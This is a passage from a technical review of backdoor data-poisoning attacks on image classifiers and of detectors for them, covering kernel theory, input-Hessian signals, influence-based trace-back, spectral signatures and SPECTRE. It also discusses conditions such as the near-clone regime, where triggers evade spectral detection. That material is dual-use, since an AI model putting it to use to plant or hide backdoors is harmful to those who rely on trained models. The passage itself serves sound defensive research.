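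A fixed kernel can also underestimate how easily a network learns a trigger. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) compares a linear classifier with a model that has an additional quadratic feature aligned with the trigger. The trigger strength needed for a given success rate scales as the poison rate to the power −1/2 without the feature, and to the power −1/4 with it. Poisoning a ten-thousandth as many examples therefore requires a trigger 100 times as strong without the feature, but only ten times as strong with it. In simulated data based on MNIST 3s and 8s, with 1% of one class poisoned, the same trigger succeeded 15% of the time without the feature and 97% with it. Seddik and Seddik chose the feature's direction instead of letting the model learn it, which favours the second model. But real networks that learned features also needed weaker triggers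 than networks whose features stayed fixed.

### Why signals for wrong labels can reverse

In kernel regression, a poisoned example that resembles no clean example gets all its support from other poisoned examples. Suppose all m of them have a similarity of 1 to one another, and the ridge is 0.2. Leaving one out leaves m − 1 to predict its label. By Granziol's formula the prediction is (m − 1)/(m − 0.8), so the leave-one-out error is

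1 − (m − 1)/(m − 0.8) = 0.2/(m − 0.8)

For a label of 1, the table gives this error and two other signals of a wrong label. The last row uses a step size of 0.1 and no ridge.

| Signal | Alone | With one companion | With four companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out error | 1 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Rise in own squared error if left out | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.0008 |
| Error after three training steps | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.13 |

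In the earlier example, the three correctly labelled frogs had a similarity of 0.8 and the same ridge, and each had a leave-one-out error of 0.2. A poisoned example therefore needs only one companion to look better supported than they do, and with 499 companions its error is 0.0004. A detector that flags the least supported examples would rank the poisoned ones as the least suspicious.

*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) shows a similar effect in a real network. The researchers stamped a red square on 20 CIFAR-10 training images and used an influence function to find the training images most responsible for the network's output on 20 triggered inputs. Only two of the 20 poisoned images were among the top 190. The approximation was only part of the problem. Even when the researchers retrained the network without individual images, leaving out a poisoned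 one often changed the loss on the triggered inputs little more than leaving out a clean one, because the other 19 were enough to sustain the backdoor. The experiment measured influence on triggered inputs, not on the poisoned images' own losses, but the same redundancy should weaken self-influence too.

The reversal doesn't always occur. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, discusses how quickly networks learn poisoned examples but notes BadNets cases where their loss is no lower than for clean examples. The calculation also assumes that poisoned examples have no similarity to clean ones, but a stamped truck is still similar to clean trucks, which have a different label. A neighbour vote using self-supervised features would probably flag the stamped truck as mislabelled. The vote would fail if it used features from a network in which the truck's nearest neighbours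 were all stamped images labelled "bird".

### Strong attacks with little input curvature

Some researchers look for the trigger in how the loss responds to changes in the input. The input Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Each of its eigenvectors is a pattern of pixel changes that can be displayed as an image, and the eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Granziol and Flynn (2025) found in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* that poisoning a logistic regression model on MNIST substantially raised the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, but hardly changed the largest eigenvalue of the ordinary Hessian, which uses derivatives with respect to the parameters. An earlier detector, *Poison as a Cure* (2019), estimates the poison signal from the main direction of the input gradients.

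Granziol's theory explains when this signal should appear. For squared loss, the input Hessian has two terms. The first is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, multiplied by itself, and its only nonzero eigenvalue is the squared length of that gradient. The poisoned block contributes

Λ = (‖∇k₀‖² / k₀²) × (Δf)²

where ∇k₀ is the rate at which the kernel value k₀ changes with the triggered input. If the first factor stays fixed, doubling the shift in the output quadruples the curvature. While the shift is still small, the curvature is much smaller, and the background curvature from clean data can hide it.

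The first factor can also be close to zero. For a Gaussian kernel, k₀ = exp(−r²/2ℓ²), the factor is r²/ℓ⁴, where r is the distance between the triggered input and the poisoned examples and ℓ is the length scale over which similarity fades. Granziol calls it the near-clone regime when r is much smaller than ℓ. Similarity is then close to its maximum, so the attack has nearly its full effect. But a Gaussian curve is flat at its peak, so moving the input slightly barely changes the output.

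With 500 poisoned examples, k = 1, c = 50 and ℓ = 1, an input at distance 1 has a kernel value of 0.61. The attack shifts the output by 0.55 and adds curvature of 0.30. At distance 0.1, the attack is stronger, shifting the output by 0.90, but the added curvature is only 0.008, which is 37 times smaller. A linear kernel has no such flat peak, and Granziol finds no intrinsic lag between the attack's effect and its visibility in that case.

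Granziol's claim that near-clone attacks are "provably spectrally undetectable" is too broad. The formula omits the second term of the input Hessian, the prediction error times the second derivatives of the output. In the example, with the loss measured against the target label, that term adds a curvature of about 0.09, more than ten times the first term. But this curvature is nearly the same in every direction, so it doesn't reveal the trigger. More importantly, the theorem doesn't cover the spectrum of the Gram matrix. Near-identical poisoned examples have a similarity close to 1, so their block of the matrix has an eigenvalue of about 500, however flat the kernel is at its peak.

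### The lag in trained ResNets

Granziol tested the theory on 110-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a small L-shaped trigger. At each poison rate, Granziol measured the attack success rate and the trigger's "visibility", which is the squared cosine between the trigger pattern and the top eigenvector of the input Hessian averaged over the dataset. As the poison rate rose, the attack became effective before this overlap became noticeable. Granziol shows the lag only in graphs, so its exact size is uncertain.

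In the main version of the experiment, the attacker controls the training process and chooses new images to poison for each pass through the data. In a second version, which is closer to ordinary BadNets poisoning, the poisoned images stay the same throughout. The results were similar, though the attacks were slightly less successful.

The second version also shows that the trigger can be present in the spectrum even when its overlap with the top eigenvector is low. At a poison rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, the top eigenvector had the largest overlap with the trigger, 0.50. At 2% the largest overlap was 0.38 and belonged to the second eigenvector, and at 3% it was 0.50 and belonged to the first again. Someone who looked only at the top eigenvector could therefore miss the trigger at 2%, even though more of the data was poisoned than at 1%. Measuring the overlap requires knowing the trigger. A defender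 who doesn't know it would have to recognise it in an image of the eigenvector, and the experiment doesn't test how often people or algorithms could do so.

Another attack warps images so slightly that people hardly notice. The top eigenvector still showed a grid pattern at a poison rate of only 0.1%, so a trigger that is hard to see in an image can still show up in the input Hessian.

Granziol also tried to suppress backdoors by penalizing the squared length of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. At a poison rate of 2%, with randomly cropped and flipped training images, a strong penalty reduced the attack success rate to 6.6%, with a clean accuracy of 75.2%. With a penalty a tenth as strong, the attack success rate was 82.1% and clean accuracy was 80.9%. When Granziol trained the network with the strong penalty for 450 epochs instead of 90, clean accuracy rose to 79.1%, but the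 attack success rate rose to 70.7%, so the penalty had delayed the backdoor more than it had prevented it.

### Neural collapse

Long training can hide poisoned examples among clean ones in the last layer. This happens through neural collapse, in which the features of each class converge on a single point and the class averages become equally distant from one another. If the collapse is complete, all pairs of images with the same label are equally similar, and the separate eigenvalue for the poisoned group disappears.

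Granziol uses neural collapse to argue that real networks reach the near-clone regime. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, the average features of the nine other classes lay 5.1 to 6.2 units from the clean average of the target class. Adding the trigger to the images reduced these distances to between 1.1 and 1.8. The target class's clean images had a spread of 2.2, so the triggered images were well inside the region it occupied. But they were packed more tightly than clean images, so the collapse was incomplete, and last-layer similarity could still show a compact group close to the centre of the class.

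This may also explain why *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* shows poisoned images as a separate cluster. Its pictures come from t-SNE, which draws data in two dimensions and keeps close neighbours together but doesn't reliably preserve larger distances. A compact group in the middle of the bird class could therefore look like a separate cluster.

Poisoning can also disrupt the collapse. In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024) measured how far features spread within classes relative to the distances between classes. On German traffic signs, this measure rose from 0.16 without poison to 1.35 with 5% poison and 5.06 with 20%. On CIFAR-10 they found no significant difference. Poisoned traffic signs may remain more distinct from clean examples of the target class, but the measure covers all classes together, so it doesn't show which examples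 are responsible.

Triggered and clean inputs may be easier to tell apart in earlier layers than in the last one. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) compared clean inputs from the target class with triggered inputs in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with BadNets poison. Their features were similar in the last feature layer. In earlier layers of the second half of the network, the features of clean inputs were already closer to the centre of the target class than those of triggered inputs.

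The empirical NTK includes contributions from these earlier layers, so it could separate poisoned from clean examples where last-layer similarity does not. But training also aligns the NTK with the labels. Seleznova and colleagues even assume in their model that all pairs with the same label have a single kernel value, which would leave no trace of a backdoor within the class. They note that the values vary considerably in real networks, and that some accurate networks never undergo neural collapse.

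## Can a kernel trace a triggered input back to the poisoned examples?

Once an attack has succeeded, the defender can rank the training examples by their similarity to the triggered input. The poisoned examples contain the same trigger, so a kernel that responds to it should rank them near the top. Two studies tried this with the empirical NTK and got almost perfect results. Their results conflict on last-layer similarity, which needs far less computation. Both studies also made the task easier than it would be in a real investigation.

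### Poison forensics

Researchers first traced backdoors by testing clusters of training examples rather than ranking individual ones. The method of Shan and colleagues clusters the examples by their effect on the model's parameters, then makes the model unlearn a cluster. If the attack still works, the method rules out that cluster. It repeats this until only the examples that the attack depends on remain.

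Leaving out one poisoned example at a time has little effect when others can sustain the backdoor. Testing whole clusters avoids this problem. The method also withstood four countermeasures that the researchers designed to defeat it. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extends poison forensics to models that many clients train together, and aims to find the clients responsible. *UTrace* (2024) traces poisoning in collaborative learning to the owners of the data.

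### Checking the five nearest neighbours

Engel and colleagues took their poisoned data and network design from Shan and colleagues but used kernels to compare images. They trained a 21-layer convolutional network with about 820,000 parameters on CIFAR-10, where a tenth of the training images had a yellow square and were labelled "deer". Their rule flags a test image if at least three of its five nearest neighbours are poisoned. They applied it to two copies of the test set, one clean and one with the square on every image.

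The last two columns of the table compare the network with the second classifier that Engel and colleagues build from each kernel. The second-to-last column gives the two models' rank correlation on triggered images, and the last gives the difference in their accuracy on those images, in percentage points. "Accuracy" here must mean how often a model gives the attacker's label. Measured against the true labels, the network would be right only about a tenth of the time, so no classifier could be 81 points less accurate.

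| Kernel | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Correlation, triggered images | Accuracy difference, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace NTK | 99.99 | 100.00 | 0.57 | +0.1 |
| Trace NTK without normalisation | 99.99 | 99.97 | 0.13 | +0.1 |
| Projected trace NTK | 99.99 | 99.97 | 0.42 | +1.3 |
| Projected pseudo-NTK | 99.99 | 100.00 | 0.67 | −1.3 |
| Embedding kernel | 99.71 | 100.00 | 0.26 | −14.0 |
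| Last-layer cosine | 1.65 | 50.61 | 0.45 | −81.3 |

With any of the tangent kernels, the rule caught nearly every triggered image and wrongly flagged about one clean image in 10,000. A kernel could do this without closely matching the network's behaviour. The unnormalised trace NTK caught 99.97% of triggered images, although its correlation with the network on those images was only 0.13. The embedding kernel, which uses activations from several layers and no gradients, did almost as well. The projected pseudo-NTK took one minute to compute and the projected trace NTK about nine.

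The rule needs a list of the poisoned training images, so this experiment tests input screening, not auditing. The result is still relevant to trace-back, because an investigator who looked up the five nearest neighbours of a triggered image would nearly always see a yellow square in at least three of them, which would probably be enough to recognise the attack. But Engel and colleagues don't report how many of the roughly 5,000 poisoned images rank above the clean ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether the investigator could find the rest this way. The poison rate is also high, so each triggered image has thousands of possible poisoned neighbours.

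### Information loss

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, tested trace-back more directly by counting how many of the poisoned images each method ranked near the top. Their own method scores a group of training examples by how much less certain the model would be about the query without them. An ordinary trained network gives a single output with no measure of uncertainty, so they replace it with Gaussian process regression, using the empirical NTK as the kernel. The variance of its prediction for the query x\* is

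v = K(x\*, x\*) − kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k

Here k lists the query's kernel values with the training examples, K is their Gram matrix, and σ² is the ridge, which now represents noise in the labels. The information loss for a group S is

½ log (variance without S / variance with all the data)

Neither formula contains a label or a prediction error, so an example can get a high score even if the network has learned it perfectly and its loss gradient is close to zero.

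Suppose five poisoned examples and the query all have a similarity of 1 to one another and 0 to every clean example, and σ² is 0.2. With all five included, the variance is 0.2/5.2, or about 0.038. Leaving out one raises it to 0.2/4.2, or about 0.048, an information loss of 0.11. Leaving out any clean example changes nothing. Leaving out all five raises the variance to 1, an information loss of 1.63.

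Checking every possible group would take far too long, so the method builds the group one example at a time:

1. For each remaining training example, calculate how much the query's variance would rise without it.
2. Remove the example that causes the largest rise.
3. Recalculate with the examples that are left, and repeat.

In the example, the five removals are worth 0.11, 0.14, 0.19, 0.30 and 0.90. Each removal makes the remaining poisoned examples more important, so the method keeps selecting from the same group. This helps find a backdoor, where many examples can substitute for one another.

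Conditioning on nearly the whole training set takes a lot of computation. A second method, information gain, starts with no training data and adds whichever example reduces the variance most. The values in the worked example then come in reverse order, from 0.90 down to 0.11, so each additional poisoned example reduces the variance by less. Information gain therefore tends to select varied examples, and it might select some clean ones before it has found all the poisoned ones.

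Tailor and colleagues proved that the two methods agree when σ² is large enough. Both then select the examples with the largest squared kernel values with the query, so information loss reduces to a nearest-neighbour search with the empirical NTK. To reduce computation, Tailor and colleagues also projected the gradients to 4,096 dimensions and used the gradient of only one class score.

### Finding fifty poisoned images

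For the backdoor test, Tailor and colleagues stamped 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, 50 from each class, with a random black-and-white pattern of 3 by 3 pixels. Each class had its own pattern. They gave each stamped image the label of the next class in the list, so stamped cats were labelled "deer". They trained a ResNet-9 on this data, and the attack succeeded almost every time without reducing accuracy on clean images. They then used 100 triggered test images as queries. For a stamped cat, the correct answers were the 50 stamped cats in the training set.

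The table gives the share of these 50 images that each method placed in its top 50, and the mean reciprocal rank, which scores a query 1 if the highest-ranked correct image is first, ½ if it is second, and so on. TRAK is an influence method that compares projected gradients and simplifies the Hessian.

| Method | Recall in the top 50 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Information loss | 1.000 | 0.999 |
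| Last-layer cosine | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| Information gain | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 0.058 | 0.504 |
| Loss-gradient similarity | 0.010 | 0.217 |
| TRAK | 0.009 | 0.189 |
| Random choice | 0.011 | 0.045 |

Information loss found all 50 images for almost every query. Last-layer similarity missed fewer than one of the 50 on average, so the tangent features improved on it only slightly. The influence function found about three, although it often placed one of them near the top of its ranking. Loss-gradient similarity and TRAK found no more than random choice would, probably because the network had learned the poisoned examples so well that their loss gradients were tiny.

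The comparison put the weaker methods at a disadvantage. Tailor and colleagues calculated loss-gradient similarity only at the last checkpoint, unlike the full TracIn method, and they used one trained network for TRAK, which normally averages over several. TRAK did much better in another of their experiments, in which they removed the top-ranked training images for a clean query, retrained the network and checked whether it now misclassified the query. On CIFAR-10, TRAK's results were very close to those of information loss. A method can therefore identify the training data that matters for ordinary predictions and still fail to find the poisoned examples behind a backdoor.

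The test was also much easier than searching the whole training set. Tailor and colleagues say the set-up otherwise matched their removal experiment, in which a method could choose only from training images with the same label as the query. The 1.1% recall reported for choosing 50 images at random supports this, since it fits a pool of about 5,000. Choosing from all 50,000 training images would find only 0.1% of the poisoned ones on average. For a stamped cat, the pool would consist of 50 stamped cats labelled "deer" and 4,950 clean deer.

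If so, a method could find the poisoned images because they show cats, without responding to the trigger. Even a network that had never seen the trigger might do well. The near-perfect recall of information loss and last-layer similarity is therefore weak evidence that either one detects the trigger. A better test would include the clean cats, or use queries and poisoned images that share a trigger but come from different classes, as Engel and colleagues did.

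### The conflict over last-layer similarity

Last-layer similarity apparently failed in one study and nearly matched the best method in the other. Both studies used the cosine similarity of the activations just before the output, so normalisation doesn't explain the difference.

Engel and colleagues suggest that neural collapse makes last-layer similarity less informative, because all images in a class end up looking alike. They did not test this. About 9,500 training images had the label "deer", and 5,000 of those were poisoned. If collapse were complete and the network placed every triggered image in this group, each would be equally similar to all 9,500, and the five neighbours their rule uses would be a random sample of them. At least three of the five would be poisoned about 55% of the time. The same would be true for the 1,000 clean deer in the test set, so the rule's precision would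 be about 91%.

A recall of 50.61% is close to that prediction, but it is incompatible with a precision of 1.65%, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong. With 10,000 triggered test images, that recall means the rule flagged 5,061 of them. Even if it had also flagged all 10,000 clean images, its precision would have been 34%.

The two figures may be in the wrong columns. In that case the rule caught only 165 triggered images and wrongly flagged about as many clean ones. Five training images picked at random would include at least three poisoned ones 0.9% of the time, so a recall of 1.65% would mean the neighbours were not much better than random. This reading also fits the last column of the first table, where the classifier based on last-layer similarity gave the attacker's label to fewer than 19% of triggered images.

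But that result is hard to explain. The network computes its class scores directly from the last-layer activations, and it labelled nearly every triggered image "deer". A second classifier that uses similarities between the same activations should also be able to label them "deer", and neural collapse would make that easier. An error in calculating the result seems more likely to me than a general weakness of the last layer, though nobody has checked.

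The attacks also differ. Engel and colleagues used one trigger for all classes, so the poisoned images nearest to a triggered truck could show any kind of object. In Tailor and colleagues' test, the poisoned images showed the same kind of object as the query, and every clean image in the pool probably showed something else. Their figure of 0.985 therefore probably overstates how well last-layer similarity works, but the figures from Engel and colleagues are too doubtful to be evidence against the method.

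### Correcting influence functions

Influence methods perform poorly mostly because of how they weight examples, and there are at least two ways to correct this. In 2022, Zayd Hammoudeh and Daniel Lowd proposed renormalised influence, which divides each loss gradient by its length before comparing it with others. In the linear example, this correction moved the poisoned frog back above the clean car in the ranking.

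Tailor and colleagues analyse a related method, RelatIF, which divides the influence of one example on another by the square roots of their self-influences. They show that in a network with one output, the prediction errors cancel except for their signs, so the rest of the score depends only on the tangent features and the ridge, as information loss does. Their backdoor test includes neither RelatIF nor renormalised influence, so it doesn't show whether information loss finds more poisoned examples than a normalised influence function would.

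Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, changed the query instead. Their method starts from a single test image that the attack has affected:

1. Estimate each training example's influence on the query with its wrong predicted label, using EK-FAC.
2. Give the query a random new label and alter the image, for example by blurring, rotating or recolouring it.
3. Estimate the influences again and record how much each one changed.
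4. Repeat the second and third steps with other labels and alterations.
5. Flag a training example if its influence fell by more than a set threshold in nearly every repetition.

The poisoned examples support the attacker's label on images with the trigger, so their influence should fall whenever the label changes or the alteration damages the trigger. Clean examples should show no consistent pattern. Changing the label may also help because the network is almost certain of the attacker's label, which makes the query's original loss gradient tiny. The direction of that gradient depends on how the network divides the small remaining probability among the other classes. A different label produces a large error and a clearer gradient.

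Li and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-18 networks with BadNets poison in 500 CIFAR-10 images or 350 CIFAR-100 images. The table gives precision and recall as percentages, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Precision, CIFAR-10 | Recall, CIFAR-10 | Precision, CIFAR-100 | Recall, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 1.9 | 93.6 | 1.4 | 100 |
| EK-FAC | 2.8 | 67.1 | 3.2 | 70.0 |
| Δ-Influence, new label only | 4.0 | 97.5 | 3.1 | 99.1 |
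| Δ-Influence, altered image only | 14.4 | 68.9 | 7.6 | 50.6 |
| Δ-Influence, both | 17.6 | 99.1 | 37.3 | 96.9 |

On CIFAR-10, EK-FAC alone flagged about 12,000 images, including about 335 of the 500 poisoned ones. Δ-Influence flagged about 2,800, including all but four or five of the poisoned ones. Changing the label produced most of the gain in recall, and altering the image removed many of the false alarms.

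The method still flagged more than four clean images for every poisoned one on CIFAR-10. It also needs a threshold, which Li and colleagues chose on a small validation set to balance detection against false alarms. Choosing it this way seems to require some examples already known to be poisoned, which a defender with a single bad output would not have. Li and colleagues did not compare the method with last-layer similarity or the empirical NTK.

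### Removal and retraining

A defender who has found the suspected examples still needs to remove the backdoor. Li and colleagues retrained their poisoned networks without the images that their method found, but neither Engel and colleagues nor Tailor and colleagues did this. Li and colleagues tried three attacks on both CIFAR datasets: BadNets, Witches' Brew (a clean-label attack that makes the network misclassify one chosen test image), and a faint pattern spread over the whole image. Retraining without the examples that Δ-Influence flagged reduced the attack success rate to below 5% in all six cases, with little loss of accuracy. With EK-FAC alone, this worked in three of the six.

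False alarms matter because they remove useful training data. Li and colleagues showed this on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, with a black patch on 858 training images. Starting from one triggered test image, EK-FAC and Δ-Influence both found at least 99% of the poisoned images, and retraining without the images they flagged reduced the attack success rate below 1%. But EK-FAC's precision was 22.1% and its retrained network's accuracy was 68.7%, compared with 49.0% and 79.7% for Δ-Influence. With ten triggered test images instead of one, the precision of Δ-Influence rose to 67.2%, while accuracy hardly changed.

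Li and colleagues got results similar to retraining from scratch by training the existing network further on the remaining data. Two faster methods, which try to erase the flagged examples' influence from the network directly, also removed the backdoors. But they reduced accuracy considerably, because they also erased what the network had learned from clean images flagged by mistake.

The results for Witches' Brew are harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, but removing everything it flagged stopped the attack. Removing the other 80.6% instead left the attack fully effective. Li and colleagues conclude that only a few poisoned images caused the misclassification and that Δ-Influence found them.

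The comparison doesn't quite establish this. At a precision of 3.3%, the flagged set contained about 97 poisoned images and more than 2,800 clean ones, whereas the other set contained only poisoned images. The clean images also influenced the query, and removing so many of them could have changed the prediction for one test image on its own. Removing only the 97 poisoned images would have distinguished between the two explanations.

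Li and colleagues also tried starting from a known poisoned training image instead of the misclassified test image. For Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, the method found 8.4% of the poisoned images, and the attack still worked after retraining. On CIFAR-100, it found 84.0%, and retraining stopped the attack. In this attack, the poisoned training images carry faint patterns that the test image lacks, so similarity to one of them doesn't reliably identify the others. With BadNets, the same patch appears in the poisoned training images and the test image, and Li and colleagues say that either starting point can work.

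## Which baselines must a backdoor detector beat, and what is a fair test?

Most standard detectors for auditing a training set use activations or losses from an ordinary training run. A detector based on the empirical NTK also needs gradients, so it should either find more of the poison or raise fewer false alarms than they do.

### Rare poison and false alarms

The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that a detector flags. Suppose 1% of 50,000 training images are poisoned, and a detector catches 95% of them at a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 475 of the 500 poisoned images and 2,475 of the 49,500 clean ones. Its precision is 475/2,950, or 16%, although its AUROC could be 0.95 or higher.

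The table shows the precision of a detector that catches 95% of the poison, for several poison rates and false positive rates.

| Poison rate | 5% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 49% |
| 0.05% | 1% | 5% | 32% |

How much false positives matter depends on what the defender does with the flagged images. Deleting 2,475 clean images out of 49,500 probably lowers the model's accuracy only slightly, but checking 2,950 images by hand takes a lot of work. If the dataset is clean, the same detector still flags 2,500 images, and a company that buys data from many contributors might accuse honest people of sabotage.

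### Activation clustering

A network may label both a clean image of a bird and an image of a truck stamped with a backdoor trigger as "bird", but it relies on different features in each case. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for this difference in the network's activations.

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the activations of its last hidden layer for every training example.
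2. Divide the examples by class and reduce each one's activations to ten numbers, using independent component analysis.
3. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each example to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the clusters stop changing.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means produces two clusters even if the class is clean. For this check, Chen and colleagues recommend training a new network without the suspected cluster and using it to classify the removed examples. If they are stamped trucks labelled "bird", the new network should classify most of them as trucks. For each cluster, the researchers divided the number of examples to which the new network gave their own label by the number to which it gave the most common other label. Across ten classes, this ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned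 clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

This check requires another training run, so they also tried the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the two clusters are. It was less reliable because the scores overlapped: clean classes scored up to 0.11, and poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33.

The clustering correctly classified 99.97% of the examples as poisoned or clean in a set of handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels achieved only 58.6%. The method made no errors on traffic signs or film reviews. But the attacker had poisoned at least a tenth of the target class in all these tests, which makes a separate cluster easier to find.

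Later results were less favourable. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean features don't separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10 images. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested the silhouette score on triggers that work in unpoisoned networks and found that many sets of clean images scored higher than sets that included triggered images.

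### Spectral signatures as a kernel method

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) look for a single direction that separates poisoned examples from the rest of their class.

1. Train a network on the suspect data and take the feature vectors of all the examples in one class.
2. Subtract the class's average vector from each of them, and make the results the rows of a matrix M.
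3. Find the top singular vector v, which is the direction in which the rows vary most.
4. Give example i the score (M_i · v)², where M_i is its row.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number removed is 1.5 times an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples.
6. Do the same for every other class, then train a new network on what remains.

The scores depend only on inner products between feature vectors. The top singular vector satisfies Mv = σu, where σ is the largest singular value of M and u is the top eigenvector of MMᵀ. The score of example i is therefore σ²u_i². The matrix MMᵀ is the Gram matrix of the centred features. It follows from the ordinary Gram matrix by subtracting the average of each row and each column and adding back the overall average. Spectral signatures are thus already a kernel method, and with last-layer features the kernel is last-layer similarity.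 (Tran and colleagues report results for a slightly earlier layer, where the method removed the most poisoned images on average.)

In the earlier example of 5,000 clean birds and 500 poisoned images, the poisoned group corresponded to only the second-largest eigenvalue. Centring removes what all the images have in common, so the largest eigenvalue is now about 409 and its eigenvector separates the two groups. Each poisoned image scores 100 times as high as a clean one.

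Replacing the Gram matrix with one from the empirical NTK gives a tangent-kernel version of the same detector. The trace NTK already includes last-layer similarity, so it is useful to compare the detector's results with each matrix on the same trained network. Any improvement would then come from the gradients of the earlier layers. Memory use is manageable because the matrix for one CIFAR-10 class has only 25 million entries.

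The original method already works well against simple triggers. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 images with a small mark, sometimes a single pixel, to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. In most runs, at most ten poisoned images remained after the removal step. In the worst case, with planes labelled "bird", 57 of 250 remained, but retraining still reduced the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. The rate for a network trained on clean data was 1.2%.

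The method achieves this with low precision. With a limit of 250, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, so at most 6.7% of the removed images are poisoned. The retrained networks were about as accurate on clean images as before.

Tran and colleagues also proved that the top direction separates the two groups well if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Here the two μs are the groups' average feature vectors, ε is the poisoned share of the class, and σ² is now an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The formula requires the averages to be at least 7.7σ apart if 10% of the class is poisoned, and at least 24.5σ apart if only 1% is. The method can work with a smaller distance, but the formula shows why rare poison is harder to find.

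Researchers still use spectral signatures. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses them to select suspicious examples when many clients train a model together, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts them to models of computer code.

### SPECTRE and robust whitening

The direction in which a class varies most may be unrelated to the trigger. Suppose the features of 5,000 clean images have a variance of 100 in one direction, perhaps because backgrounds differ, and 1 in another. The attacker adds 125 images shifted by 5 in the second direction. This raises the variance there only to about 1.6, so spectral signatures still scores images along the first direction, where the poisoned images do not stand out.

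*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) solves this by whitening the features, which means rescaling them so that the clean images vary equally in every direction. In the example, the variances become 1 and 1.6, so the second direction now stands out. The average squared distance from the centre in that direction is 1 for clean images and about 26 for poisoned ones.

The defender doesn't know which images are clean, so SPECTRE estimates the clean images' average and covariance with a robust method that limits the effect of a small corrupted group. Whitening with the ordinary covariance of all the images would give every direction a variance of 1 and erase the signal. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives a theoretical example in which the detector fails without robust whitening.

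SPECTRE then gives each whitened feature vector h the score

hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ − I)/(‖Σ‖ − 1))

Σ is the covariance matrix of all the whitened features, I is the identity matrix, ‖Σ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ, and Tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Q. With α = 0, every direction counts equally, and with a very large α, only the top direction counts. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which in the example gives the second direction about 55 times the weight of the first. This helps when an attacker uses several triggers and the poison spreads over several directions.

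The table gives attack success rates, as percentages, after each defence removed images from CIFAR-10 and the researchers retrained the network. The trigger was one pixel in images of trucks labelled "deer".

| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2 | 0.4 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| 250 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 0.1 |
| 125 | 62.7 | 83.4 | 84.2 | 0.0 |

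With 125 poisoned images, the two older defences made the attack more successful, because they removed clean deer images and left most of the poisoned ones. The comparison may be a little unfair to clustering, because although Hayase and colleagues specified which cluster to use, they removed images from it at random.

These results conflict with those of Tran and colleagues, whose spectral method removed nearly all of the poison in most of their tests with 250 images. The networks, classes and triggers differed, and the method is evidently sensitive to such details. Beating it in one set-up is therefore weak evidence for a new detector, especially if the comparison omits SPECTRE.

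SPECTRE needs an estimate of the number of poisoned images, but it identifies the target class on its own. It chose the right class in every test where the undefended attack succeeded more than 33% of the time. It needs no clean data, although some later comparisons describe it as needing some.

### Examples that a network learns too quickly

Networks tend to learn isolated label errors late, but they can learn a backdoor early. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks. In every case, the average loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

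After about 20 epochs many clean images also have a low loss, so Li and colleagues change the training procedure to keep the groups apart:

1. For the first 20 epochs, train normally on examples with a loss above 0.5, but raise the loss of any example that falls below 0.5. Clean images tend to stay near this value, while many poisoned ones fall below it anyway.
2. Isolate the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
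3. For the remaining 80 epochs, lower the loss on the other examples and raise it on the isolated ones.

The method makes the network unlearn the trigger from an isolated set of only 500 images, so at least 4,500 of the 5,000 poisoned images remained in the training data. Against BadNets, it reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 3.0%, and accuracy on clean images was slightly higher than without the defence.

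Li and colleagues' method is less impressive as a detector. When they isolated 20% of the data and trained a new network on the rest, the attack success rate was 11.2%. A kernel method that finds a small, pure group of poisoned images could also supply the sample for unlearning, so high precision among the top-ranked examples may be useful even if recall is low.

Li and colleagues also used activation clustering and spectral signatures to select 1% of the training set. Both methods were precise against BadNets and one other attack but did poorly against four others. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results to complex triggers that cover the whole image.

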